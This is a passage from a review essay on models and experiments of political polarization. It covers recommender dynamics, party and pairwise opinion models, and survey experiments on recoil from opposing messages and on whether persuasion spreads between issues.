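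To find out which side a user is on, a recommender can pick one of two items that point in roughly opposite directions, show it for a trial period and add up the ratings. If the total is negative, it switches to the other item for good. Noisy ratings require a longer trial, but the expected regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Trying the wrong item does little harm, because a user who dislikes it shifts towards the other one. The method works only if the user likes one item and dislikes the other, and only exact opposites guarantee this for almost every user.

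### How the catalogue affects the number of camps

If a user keeps seeing one item they like, their opinions converge to it. Since users see only items they like, this result doesn't depend on recoil, and different users can converge to different items. Dean and Morgenstern point out that the final spread of opinions depends on the initial opinions and on what the catalogue contains. When there are fewer items than users, everyone near an item ends up at the same point. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety *mode collapse*.

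The political example here is an added illustration, but its outcome follows directly from the tangent law. Suppose there are two issues, guns and climate, and the recommender always shows each user their favourite item. One catalogue has four items that each address a single issue. Two are for and against stricter gun rules, (1, 0) and (-1, 0), and two are for and against stricter climate rules, (0, 1) and (0, -1). Another catalogue has two items along a party line, one for stricter rules on both issues, (0.71, 0.71), and one against them, (-0.71, -0.71).

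| | Start | Single-issue catalogue | Party catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.80, 0.60) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Ben | (0.60, -0.80) | (0, -1) | (-0.71, -0.71) |
| Carla | (0.80, -0.60) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Inner product of Ben and Carla | 0.96 | 0 | -1 |

If opinions start evenly spread round the circle, the single-issue catalogue produces four equal camps and the party catalogue produces two. In the four camps, each person has a view on only one issue, so there is no issue alignment. With the party catalogue, everyone's stance on guns matches their stance on climate. Ben and Carla start on the same side of both issues but end up as complete opponents, because Carla leans very slightly towards one party item and Ben towards the other.

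The catalogue sets only the maximum number of camps. With the single-issue catalogue, a recommender could show each user only the gun item they lean towards, and everyone would end up in one of two camps. For a user at 80 degrees, who cares mostly about the climate, repeating the gun item instead of the climate item would raise total regret from 0.02 to about 2.2, which is negligible over 1,000 items. A platform that looked only at average liking would therefore have almost no reason to prefer four camps to two.

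### How mixing items can hold opinions still

To keep a user's opinion from changing, Dean and Morgenstern propose that a platform mix items whose effects on that opinion cancel out. If the platform instead keeps showing the item closest to the user's opinion, and the two don't match exactly, the opinion converges to that item and doesn't return, so regret grows in proportion to the number of items shown.

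Suppose the recommender wants to keep Ana at (0.8, 0.6) and has a gun item, (1, 0), and a combined item, (0.6, 0.8), which lie on either side of her, 37 and 16 degrees away. For a small step size, an item at angle $\theta$ from a user turns her by about $\eta\cos\theta\sin\theta$ radians, where the cosine is her agreement with the item and the sine is the part of the item at right angles to her opinion. The gun item therefore turns Ana by $0.48\eta$ one way, and the combined item by $0.27\eta$ the other way. If she sees the gun item 36 percent of the time and the combined item 64 percent of the time, the turns cancel on average.

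The balance is also stable. If a run of gun items moves Ana 5 degrees towards guns, the gun item then turns her by only $0.45\eta$ and the combined item by $0.34\eta$, so the same mix moves her back on average.

For any number of issues, let $\alpha_i$ be the probability of showing item $v_i$, and let

$$\Sigma=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v_iv_i^{\top}$$

On average, one item changes the opinion $u$ to $u+\eta\Sigma u$ before rescaling. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, this average change does not alter its direction. Over many items, opinions drift towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the recommender has to find probabilities that make the user's original opinion that eigenvector. For Ana's mix, the eigenvalue is 0.82 for her own direction and 0.18 for the direction at right angles to it.

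Dean and Morgenstern prove that the user then converges to the chosen direction with high probability, but only if the step size shrinks over time. With a fixed step size, every item keeps moving the user by a definite amount. An approximate calculation suggests that Ana would typically stay within about 6 degrees of her starting point with $\eta = 0.1$, and within 2 degrees with $\eta = 0.01$. That might be good enough in practice, but the platform does not choose the step size, because it describes how sensitive the user is.

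The formal guarantee has little practical use because it includes a constant known only to be below 175. If the constant were close to 175, the bound for Ana would be uninformative until she had seen billions of items, although the simulations converge much sooner.

Mixing also requires that the user's opinion be a sum of positive multiples of the available items, after reversing any that the user dislikes. No item may have too much weight in this sum relative to how well it agrees with the user. Standard optimization software can check efficiently whether a suitable mix exists. With two issues, the conditions hold exactly when the catalogue has an item on each side of the user and these two items are less than 90 degrees apart.

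This rule, which follows from the formula for $\Sigma$, means that a platform may be unable to keep the opinions of people with mixed views stable. Suppose a catalogue combines the four single-issue items with the two party items. Ana lies between a gun item and a party item that are 45 degrees apart, so a mix of the two can hold her in place. Carla, at (0.8, -0.6), lies between an item for stricter gun laws and one against stricter climate policy, which are exactly 90 degrees apart. The effects of showing her equal numbers of the two would cancel on average, but nothing would bring her back after a random swing. The platform could preserve the views of consistent partisans but not hers, unless someone made items that combined positions the way she does.

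Keeping opinions still also lowers the ratings a platform receives. Ana's average rating for her mix is about 0.90, so her regret for liking grows to about 97 over 1,000 items. If the platform repeated the gun item instead, that regret would total less than 0.3. A recommender trained only on ratings would therefore learn to shift her opinions.

### Learning what a user thought at the start

To preserve a user's opinion, the recommender first has to measure it, but each item it shows to do so changes the opinion. Suppose it shows a new user the gun item and gets a rating of 0.8. With two issues, the user's opinion must have been (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, -0.6). With $\eta = 1$, the item has already moved it to (0.94, 0.35) or (0.94, -0.35). If the recommender next shows the climate item (0, 1) and gets a rating of 0.35, that rating understates the user's original support for stricter climate policy,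 which was 0.6. The recommender can calculate the original value from the ratings and the items it showed.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that this works in general if the items cover every dimension. The ratings then distinguish the user's original opinion from any other opinion close to it. They assume exact ratings and a known step size, and leave noisy ratings to future work. The method recovers only the opinion the user had when the recommender began, which earlier recommendations may already have shaped.

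### Adding diversity, friends and creators

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, users react only to recommended items. Three models from 2026 add other parts of a real platform, but only one includes multiple issues.

De Pasquale and colleagues use a simple one-issue model to show the effect of diverse content. An opinion $x$ runs from 0 to 1, and an item with stance $r$ changes it to

$$x'=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha r$$

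where $\alpha$ is the strength of influence. The recommender shows $r = 1$ to everyone above 0.5 and $r = 0$ to everyone else. Users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 therefore end up at opposite extremes, although nobody ever recoils. To counter this, the recommender shows a random stance instead with probability $\varepsilon$. In simulations with 100 users, 30 steps and 200 trials, raising $\varepsilon$ reduced both polarization and engagement.

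Recommending a few random items still leaves the two groups far apart. By the update rule, users who remain above 0.5 hover around $1-\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of random items. If one item in five is random, the groups settle near 0.9 and 0.1, compared with starting averages of 0.6 and 0.4. The engagement measure is also odd because it is proportional to $x \cdot r$, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is largest when everyone sees $r = 1$, and that would produce consensus. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge a further simplification, since people sometimes engage with content because it offends them.

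Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, add social contacts and creators who adapt to their audience. A user's new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, the opinions of contacts and the content of one creator:

$$u_i'=(1-\lambda_i)\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}u_j+B_i c\Big)+\lambda_i u_i^{(0)}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the user's stubbornness, $A_{ij}$ is the influence of contact $j$ (including the user's own current opinion), and $B_i$ is the influence of the creator's content $c$. Creators likewise average their original position, their current one and the opinions of their audience.

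An ordinary recommender in this model offers each user the five creators closest to that user's opinion. The alternative offers the five closest to the average opinion of everyone within $d$ links of the user in the social network, so $d = 0$ gives the ordinary recommender. Schüepp and colleagues simulated 600 users and 50 creators on two topics. With $d = 0$, users clustered around creators. With $d = 6$, they clustered much less but were less satisfied. The best compromise was $d = 3$, where clustering dropped sharply and satisfaction stayed high.

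They also ran the model on a real Facebook network of 4,039 users, with 120 creators and three topics. The opinions were still simulated, and users in the same network community started with similar ones. The measure of clustering compares how close people are to their own cluster with how close they are to the nearest other cluster. Tight clusters covering every combination of views could score as high as two opposed camps, so the results do not show whether the design reduces issue alignment.

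In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) study the order in which networks separate and opinions diverge. In their model, 500 users each follow about 15 others and see 10 recommended posts at a time. Opinions on one issue run from -1 to 1. Users move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion, and other posts don't affect their opinion. Users can also repost what they see, or unfollow someone they disagree with and instead follow someone whose recommended post they agree with. The study compares a recommender that picks posts by opinion with one that picks them by shared connections, across 1,024 settings with 36 trials each.

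When users changed their opinions and their connections at similar rates, opinion-based recommendation tended to separate the network first and divide opinions later. Societies on this path almost always reached consensus without reposting, but a substantial share ended up polarized with it. Zhao and colleagues explain that reposts circulate many slightly different opinions, which stops people from settling on a single view. This suggests that how users share posts can matter as much as how the platform ranks them.

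All these models reduce a post to numbers. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) argues that mathematical update rules do not capture how opinions form through conversation in natural language. A good argument and an insult that take the same side are indistinguishable in a formula, even though users might react to them in opposite ways.

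### Polarization without a persuader

If users influence each other, polarization may not need a persuader at all. In the *party model*, which *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* introduces, a random issue comes up and divides people into those for and those against. The issue itself attracts nobody. Instead, people move towards those on their own side and away from those on the other:

$$w_i=u_i+\sum_{\text{same side}}\eta_{ij}u_j-\sum_{\text{other side}}\eta_{ij}u_j$$

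The number $\eta_{ij}$ is the influence of person $j$ on person $i$. Rescaling $w_i$ to length 1 gives the new opinion. The paper justifies the rule with the sociological principle that conflict with an out-group builds solidarity within the in-group.

The paper proves strong polarization, in which any two people end up with equal or opposite opinions, under two conditions. A chain of influence must connect every person to every other, and the random issues must cover all directions without strongly favouring any. The rule treats an opinion and its opposite symmetrically, so the proof can start by replacing some people's opinions with their opposites to put everyone on the same side of some plane. As long as no issue splits the group, everyone keeps moving closer together. Splits become less likely as people get closer, and from any starting point the chance that no split ever happens again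 is at least some fixed positive number. The group has this chance again after every split, so it eventually polarizes with certainty.

A small calculation shows how influence between users differs from broadcasting. Suppose Ana and Ben agree about guns and disagree about the climate. Each influences the other with strength 0.5, and every dispute is about only one of these two issues.

| Disputes so far | Ana | Ben | Inner product |
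|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.60, -0.80) | 0 |
| Guns | (0.98, 0.18) | (0.89, -0.45) | 0.80 |
| Guns twice | (1.00, -0.03) | (0.97, -0.25) | 0.98 |
| Climate | (0.45, 0.89) | (0.18, -0.98) | -0.80 |
| Climate twice | (0.25, 0.97) | (-0.03, -1.00) | -0.98 |

After two disputes about guns, Ana has switched sides on climate policy, because Ben, her ally on guns, opposes stricter climate policy. From then on they agree on both issues and keep converging. If the two disputes are about climate policy instead, Ben switches sides on guns and they become permanent opponents. One dispute of each kind returns them to where they started. If a fair coin picks the issue of each dispute, they are certain to become permanent allies or permanent opponents, with equal chances. Single-issue broadcasts, by contrast, never make anyone switch sides. When people react to each other, their opinions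 on different issues can become aligned even if nobody mentions two issues together.

### Conversations in pairs

The party model still includes events that everyone reacts to at once. The random-pairs model of Alidou and colleagues has none. If person $j$ influences person $i$, then

$$w_i=u_i+f(\langle u_i,u_j\rangle)\,u_j$$

The function $f$ determines the reaction. In the ordinary rule, $f$ is $\eta$ times the inner product. It can also be a continuous function that is weaker for disagreement than for agreement, or the fixed-size step of the signed rule. The proofs cover different cases for each kind of reaction.

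| Reaction | Two issues | Three or more issues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Any number of people | Any number of people, if all pairs are equally likely |
| Unequal attraction and repulsion | Any number of people | Three people |
| Signed rule | Any number of people | Any number of people |

The results for the ordinary and unequal rules exclude groups that start at exact right angles. The most general result for the ordinary rule is the 2025 extension by Alidou and colleagues.

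The last stage of the proof is the same in nearly every case. Suppose that reversing some opinions puts all of them within 90 degrees of each other. Each conversation then moves someone to a point between two existing opinions, so the group can never spread out, and suitable runs of conversations keep narrowing it. The hard part is to show that the population always reaches such an arrangement.

Consensus counts as polarization in these theorems, but when reactions and starting opinions are symmetric, the camps usually end up similar in size, as they do with random broadcasts.

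Alidou and colleagues conclude that polarization is probably a general feature of geometric models rather than a product of outside messages. But polarization does depend on recoil. If people ignored everyone they disagreed with, three groups at 120 degrees from each other would never move, since each disagrees with the other two. With recoil, this arrangement breaks up and two camps eventually form.

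### When topics share arguments

The overlapping-topics model by Baumann and colleagues produces alignment without recoil, but its simulated contacts change all the time. Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Ideological polarization in static networks*, tested whether the result survives when everyone has fixed contacts. In their model, a person's opinion on topic 1 changes at the rate

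$$\dot x_i^{(1)}=-x_i^{(1)}+K\sum_j w_{ij}\tanh\!\big(x_j^{(1)}+c\,x_j^{(2)}\big)$$

and the equation for topic 2 has the same form. The first term makes opinions fade. $K$ is the strength of social influence, $c$ is the overlap between topics, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at -1 and 1. The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 and are larger for contacts with similar opinions. A parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly similarity counts.

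For example, a contact might mildly support rights for same-sex couples (an opinion of 1) but strongly oppose rights for transgender people (an opinion of -2). If the two topics do not overlap, this person pushes others towards supporting same-sex couples with a force of tanh(1), or 0.76. With an overlap of 0.5, the two opinions cancel and the force is zero. As overlap grows, people with mixed views therefore lose influence and people with consistent views gain it.

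Di Ciocco and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with about 10 contacts each and ran each combination of settings 100 times. The population either reached consensus, split on one topic, formed two camps that disagreed on both, or formed up to four camps with every combination of views. When social influence is strong and the camps are equal, they calculated that two opposed camps are stable once $\beta$ exceeds 1. Four camps are stable only if $\beta$ is at least 1.145 without overlap, and higher with it, because people who disagree on one topic but agree on the other still listen to each other, which makes divisions harder to sustain.

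Opinions on each topic were also milder when the second topic divided people along different lines. This fits the pluralist idea that cross-cutting conflicts moderate each other. Once the two divisions overlapped so much that no mixed camps remained, opinions became as extreme as when only one topic divided people.

Di Ciocco and colleagues then compared the model with answers to 11 questions in the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, which they analyzed as 55 pairs of topics. Some pairs showed consensus or a split on one topic, while others showed a split on both. The model settings that best reproduced the first group overlapped little with those that best reproduced the second. Because the researchers chose the settings to fit the data, this shows that the model can reproduce the patterns, but not that overlapping arguments caused them. They also left out respondents who took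 no position.

### Telling these explanations apart

Most of these models can produce two camps that disagree on every issue, so finding such camps in a survey does not show which process created them. The models differ in what determines where the camps divide.

| Process | What sets the line of division | Usual number of camps | Depends on recoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated broadcast | The message | Two | Yes |
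| Recommender repeating a liked item | The catalogue and the choice of item | Up to one per item | No |
| Party model | Initial opinions and the order of disputes | Two | Yes |
| Pairwise exchange | Initial opinions and who talks to whom | Two | Yes |
| Overlapping topics | Which topics share arguments | One, two or four | No |

Suppose two towns watch the same television but have no contact with each other. If broadcasts polarize opinion, support for stricter gun laws should go with the same climate policy in both towns. If conversations polarize it, each town divides independently, so support for stricter gun laws could go with stricter climate policy in one town and looser policy in the other. The camps' opinions would also stop changing once the camps had formed, whereas random broadcasts keep shifting them.

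If overlapping arguments link opinions on different topics, they should link them in the same direction everywhere, unless people in different places use different arguments. But in the international survey data from Ibrahim and colleagues, social liberalism goes with left-wing economic views in the United States and with right-wing ones in Austria, so overlapping arguments are probably not the complete explanation. The data are equally consistent with people talking mostly within their own country and with each country having its own media and parties. Testing these explanations would require populations that share media but not contacts, or contacts but not media.

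## Do people recoil from messages, and does persuasion spread between issues?

The geometric model assumes that people move away from messages they disagree with, and that a message about one issue can change their opinions on another. Researchers have tested these assumptions in separate experiments. Neither holds up well as a general rule, though each holds in some cases that matter in politics.

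### The death penalty experiment

The belief that people recoil from unwelcome evidence comes largely from a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They chose 48 Stanford undergraduates with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one showing that the death penalty deters murder and one showing the opposite, along with criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms. The students then rated how far their view had shifted, from -8 (much more opposed) to +8 (much more in favour). Supporters reported an average shift of +1.5 and opponents -1.7, so the same mixed evidence seemed to have moved the two groups further apart.

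The students had also rated their shift earlier, after seeing only the result of each study, and both groups reported moving towards that result. Opponents reported a shift of +0.4 after the result in favour of the death penalty, and supporters reported -0.7 after the result against it. The recoil appeared only after they had read the details and the criticisms.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Every student saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group, and the students judged their own change in opinion. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated it with 683 people online. This time they measured opinions directly and randomly varied whether people read two reports in favour, two against, or some other combination. The 118 people who read one report on each side again said that they had moved apart, by +2.6 and -3.1.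 But the comparison between randomly assigned groups showed that people moved towards the evidence. Reading two reports in favour instead of two against raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. People's descriptions of how they have changed may reflect which side they are on more than any actual change.

This matters for the one-issue model by Dandekar and colleagues, who designed their bias parameter $b$ to reproduce the 1979 result. When the bias is weaker, with $b$ below 1, a person who hears a steady mix of views ends at the same opinion wherever they started. With $b = 0.5$ and 60 percent of the views on one side, that opinion is 0.69. A mild bias therefore exaggerates the majority view, but it doesn't split people who hear the same mix of views.

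### A month of opposing tweets

Hązła and colleagues based their case for recoil on a field experiment by Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. The researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. Each day the account shared 24 messages from politicians, media outlets and campaign groups on the other side. Everyone answered the same ten policy questions before and after the month, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more conservative views.

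The offer made Republicans 0.12 points more conservative on average, a small shift but one that chance would not easily explain. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change. Bail and colleagues also estimate a shift of 0.60 points among the 53 Republicans who could answer every question about what the account had posted. The method assumes that the offer had no effect on anyone who didn't comply, so its estimate grows as the definition of compliance gets stricter, because roughly the same total effect is divided among fewer people. The larger estimate therefore doesn't show that reading more tweets caused more recoil.

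Bail and colleagues could not tell what made the Republicans more conservative. It may have been the opposing arguments, seeing more politics of any kind, or a dislike of political elites. The geometric model implies that both parties should have recoiled, but only the Republicans clearly did. Still, this experiment resembles the model's campaigns most closely, because the accounts posted for weeks, on many issues, and from one side.

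### Experiments without recoil

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, left politicians and parties out of their experiments. In the first experiment, 89 Dutch sociology students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's rating on one of the issues, without learning anything else about that person, and rated the issue again. Most students repeated this several times with new issues and people, for a total of 617 observations.

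The students' responses were almost the reverse of biased assimilation. The further away the other person's opinion was, the more the students moved towards it. According to the fitted curve, a student moved about 10 points towards an opinion 50 points away and about 19 points towards one 90 points away. Only students within about 13 points of the other person's opinion tended to move away from it.

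A second experiment tested whether dislike causes recoil. A hundred students interacted in pairs, and in about half of the 850 interactions they could learn something unpleasant about their partner, such as that the partner had betrayed them in a game or sent them an insulting message. Students moved away from their partner's opinion in 8.7 percent of these interactions and in 7.4 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. But the treatment lowered the average rating of the partner only from 60 to 57 on a scale where 50 is neutral, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to someone they detest.

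Noise in the ratings could also hide a weak recoil. A student who happens to give an extreme answer the first time will tend to give a more moderate one the second time, and so will seem to move towards a distant opinion. Random assignment avoids this problem because researchers can compare people who saw a message with similar people who saw a different one or none.

Guess and Coppock used random assignment in all three of their experiments. Besides the death penalty experiment, they ran one that tested evidence about gun laws on 2,122 Americans, beginning about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The other tested videos about the minimum wage on 1,170 people online. The table gives the average effect of each message on people who opposed or supported the policy beforehand.

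| Policy and measure | Message | Effect on opponents | Effect on supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter gun laws, share in favour | For | +2 points | +1 point |
| | Against | -3 points | -7 points |
| Higher minimum wage, support from 1 to 7 | For | +0.77 | +0.35 |
| | Against | -0.13 | -0.48 |
| Death penalty, belief that it deters crime from 1 to 7 | For | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| | Against | -0.20 | -0.36 |

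The gun figures compare people who saw evidence with people who saw none. The wage figures compare two videos on one side with one video from each side, and the death penalty figures show the effect of each additional report. If people recoiled, opponents would become more opposed after seeing messages in favour, and supporters would become more supportive after seeing messages against. Neither happened on any of the three measures. With other measures included, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction expected if the messages persuaded people.

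The estimate for gun law opponents is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so it doesn't rule out a modest recoil. Averages can also hide a minority who recoil while most people are persuaded, but in that case opinions should spread out more after a message. Guess and Coppock found no such increase in spread for guns and no convincing one for the death penalty. Opinions on the minimum wage did spread out more after one pair of opposing videos than after neutral ones, but this could also happen if the videos persuaded some people more than others.

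In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) draws on 23 survey experiments, including these, to argue that opposed groups respond to information in the same direction and by about the same small amount, so they stay about as far apart as before. The experiments with persuasive chatbots also fit this pattern, since many people moved towards candidates and policies they had opposed.

### Where recoil may survive

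Some experiments have found exceptions. Guess and Coppock cite two, from 2014 and 2015, in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. In another, some arguments for climate action backfired among Republicans. But such results often don't generalize. Wood and Porter ran 36 versions of a well-known experiment on correcting political falsehoods, each about a different issue, and found a backfire in only one.

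Party labels are the most important exception. Guess and Coppock set aside research in which people who learn that a party supports a policy change their opinions in opposite directions, depending on whether the party is their own. Coppock's argument likewise covers information, not signals about which group supports what.

This exception matters for the geometric model because people can infer a sender's views on many other issues from a party label. Ben agrees with an anonymous argument for stricter gun laws, which has the vector (1, 0). If the same argument comes from a party known for its climate policy, the label may shift the vector to roughly (0.6, 0.8), and Ben then rejects the message on balance. The best evidence for recoil therefore comes from messages that resemble the model's bundles.

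But people who move away from an opposing party may be following their own party rather than recoiling from the other. If Ben learns that the party he dislikes wants stricter gun laws, he may infer that his own party doesn't, and adopt its position. Takács and colleagues raise a similar objection to older experiments on group identity, in which people often saw an opposing group's views together with more extreme views from their own group. Attraction to their own group could therefore explain the whole shift.

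People may also recoil more from contempt than from disagreement, but the insults in the second experiment by Takács and colleagues had too little effect to test this. None of these experiments randomly varied the tone of a political message while keeping its argument the same.

Outside experiments, people can also avoid views they dislike. Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, estimated the opinions of Reddit and Twitter users from their posts. The people a user replied to or followed covered a narrower range of opinion than the same number of random ties would. The pattern was strongest for follows on contentious topics such as abortion and gun control. This is more consistent with a model in which people ignore distant views than with one in which they keep listening and recoil, but the study doesn't track whether anyone's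 opinion changed.

### What the theorems lose without recoil

If everyone moves towards every message, a repeated broadcast unites the population. Suppose that half of each message is added to a person's opinion, whether or not they agree with it, and the result is rescaled to length 1 as usual. Three showings of the message (0.6, 0.8) then take Ben from (0.6, -0.8) to about (0.96, 0.29), so he supports stricter rules on both issues, whereas under the original rule he comes to oppose both. If the campaign continues, everyone's opinion, including his, converges to the message.

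In theory, weak recoil still splits people into two camps, but the split may take too long to matter. If the step size is 0.1 for people who agree and 0.001 for people who disagree, 25 messages reduce the tangent of supporters' angle to the message by a factor of ten. Opponents need 2,304 messages for the same reduction in their angle to the opposite point. The effects of real persuasion are small and fade within months. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found in 59 randomized experiments that political advertisements had small effects whoever sent or received them (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*).

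Weak recoil has more effect when people influence each other. The simulation by Alidou and colleagues produced two camps even with attraction of 0.9 and repulsion of 0.1. The runs they illustrate lasted 2,800 conversations, so each of the 100 people changed their opinion about 28 times. Weak recoil is probably enough because attraction gathers people into clusters, and recoil only has to stop distant clusters from settling into a balance.

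Their theorem for two issues depends only on the sign of the reaction, not its strength. Another theorem allows people to be attracted by mild disagreement and recoil only from strong disagreement, as long as every reaction has some minimum strength. But both theorems count consensus as polarization, so they don't show whether a population that recoils only from extreme opponents would split or unite.

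The experiments challenge the recoil assumption more seriously than unequal strengths would, because they suggest that people usually move toward a message rather than away from it. Lasting camps would then need another cause. Coppock suggests two causes for the gap between groups: group cues and the different information that reaches each side. A recommender that shows each user items they already like gives people different information, which can separate them without any recoil.

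### How closely are people's opinions connected?

Issue alignment makes the assumption that persuasion spreads between issues look plausible, at least in the United States. Political scientists also call this *static constraint*, a term from a 1964 essay by Philip Converse. He found it weak among ordinary voters and much stronger among politicians and activists.

Baldassarri and Gelman found that the link between people's opinions on different issues changed little up to 2004. Later studies disagree about how much it has grown since Converse's time, according to Coppock and Green's *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2022). Some find that it is stronger now, but another finds an increase only among the people most interested in politics. One recent estimate is that 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold opinions that fit together in this sense. The link between opinions and party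 is clearer. According to Bail and colleagues, party now predicts Americans' views on social policy almost three times as well as any demographic factor, such as education or age.

Coppock and Green measured the link themselves in three groups. The first, which they call elites, was made up of congressional staff, journalists and other professionals close to politics. The other two were members of the public, one group recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and the other through the survey company Lucid. Everyone answered four questions on each of four topics: railway funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and bank regulation.

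| Average correlation between two answers | Elites | Mechanical Turk | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Different topics | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These correlations are far below the +0.70 that Ibrahim and colleagues found between Americans' social and economic views. One reason is that single survey questions are noisy, while scales that combine several questions average out some of the noise. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if it made up 60 percent of the variance in the answers to each question, two opinions with a true correlation of 0.7 would still produce answers with a correlation of 0.28. The topics probably matter too, since few people regularly hear their party's position on railway funding.

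### When one opinion changes, do the others follow?

Converse distinguished static constraint from *dynamic constraint*, in which a change in one opinion leads a person to adjust others. Testing for dynamic constraint requires a message that changes one opinion but gives people no direct reason to change the rest. Coppock and Green randomly assigned 7,706 people in the three groups to read either one of four newspaper opinion pieces, each on one of the four topics, or none. All four pieces argued that government is wasteful or distorts markets. Someone who accepted this about veterans' hospitals might apply it to railways as well.

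The articles moved opinions on their own topics by an average of 0.42 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk, 0.22 among elites and 0.25 on Lucid. On other topics, the average effects were 0.004, 0.01 and -0.02, respectively. Nine of the 144 effects on other topics were statistically significant, and none remained so after a correction for the number of tests. When Coppock and Green asked again after ten days and after a month, opinions on the other topics still had not shifted to match.

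Across all three groups, the effect on other topics was -1.7 percent of the effect on the article's own topic (range of uncertainty: -8 to 6 percent). *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects the figure of 1.4 percent printed in the original paper. The result for elites alone is less certain and allows for a spillover of up to about a quarter of the effect on the article's own topic. Elites had the most closely connected opinions of the three groups, but they showed no sign of adjusting one opinion to fit another.

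Coppock and Green then tested more closely related issues. They asked people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half the respondents, the question described these employers as having deeply held religious convictions, which raised agreement by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The description did not make people more sympathetic to religion in four further questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer. When they repeated the experiment with almost 3,000 people, the only detectable change was in the opposite direction, with support for excusing local officials from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples falling by about 4 percentage points.

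They also reanalysed and repeated an experiment by Trump and White about income inequality. Changing the scale of a graph to make the rise in inequality look steeper increased the share of people who believed it had risen, by 26 percentage points in the original experiment and 23 in the repeat. People's belief that the economic system is fair fell by only 0.18 and 0.07 standard deviations, respectively. Both changes are in the direction that dynamic constraint predicts, but neither is clearly different from zero.

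Perhaps people would connect the issues if somebody pointed out the connection. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, formalizes this idea. A person has opinions $\rho_i$ and $\rho_j$ on two related issues, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Inconsistency costs them $\lambda(\rho_i-\rho_j)^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how much it bothers them. Searching their memory for the connection costs $k$, and a cue reduces this cost to $ck$, where $c$ is below 1. The person brings the second opinion into line only if

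$$\lambda(\rho_i-\rho_j)^2 > ck$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a search penalty of $k = 0.1$, a gap of 0.2 carries a penalty of only 0.04, so searching isn't worthwhile. A cue that lowers the search penalty to 0.03 makes it worthwhile.

Keskintürk tested this prediction with 2,414 Americans, who saw information about either income inequality or social mobility. Some also read a sentence saying that experts think the two may be linked. The information changed beliefs about its own subject but not about the other, even among people who read that sentence. For this group, the estimated effects on the other subject were in the expected direction but too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

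Some evidence suggests that persuasion does spread between issues. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) ran two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. They used survey answers to map how closely each opinion was connected to the others, then changed people's attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other opinions changed as well, and those closest to the target on the map typically changed more. Coppock and Green also point to an exception, in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights changed opinions on gay rights.

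Persuasion seems most likely to spread between issues that people already see as one subject, which may explain part of the disagreement. But it did not spread between religious exemptions and same-sex marriage, which are also closely related. Researchers also disagree about what an experiment can show. Baron (2022), in *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*, argues that Coppock and Green's definitions made them needlessly pessimistic about detecting dynamic constraint. Coppock and Green concede that the people an article persuades may be those whose opinions are least connected.

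### Correlated across people, separate within a person

Opinions can be closely correlated in a population even if changing one has no effect on the others. Suppose that a person's opinion on guns is the sum of two parts, one that comes from their party and one that is their own. The party part is +1 for half the population and -1 for the other half. The personal part has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to anything else. If opinions on the climate work in the same way, with an independent personal part, then

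$$\text{correlation}=\frac{\text{variance of the party part}}{\text{total variance}}=\frac{1}{1+1}=0.5$$

A persuasive article about guns might now raise everyone's support for gun laws by 0.4. Nobody's party changes, so opinions on the climate stay where they were. The correlation is still 0.5, because adding the same amount to everyone's opinion does not affect it. We can therefore learn little from the correlation about whether persuasion spreads. Mark Brandt made a related point in an interview with the Niskanen Center, where he described finding that beliefs that go together in society do not necessarily fit together in a person's mind.

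The same arithmetic shows how separate messages can align opinions on different issues. Suppose that opinions on guns and the climate start out unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Half the population hears arguments for stricter gun laws and arguments for stricter climate policy, which each add 1 to the opinion they address. The other half hears the opposite arguments, which each subtract 1. The correlation rises from 0 to 0.5 because the people who hear arguments for stricter policy on one issue also hear them on the other. Nobody has recoiled from a message, and no argument has affected more than one issue.

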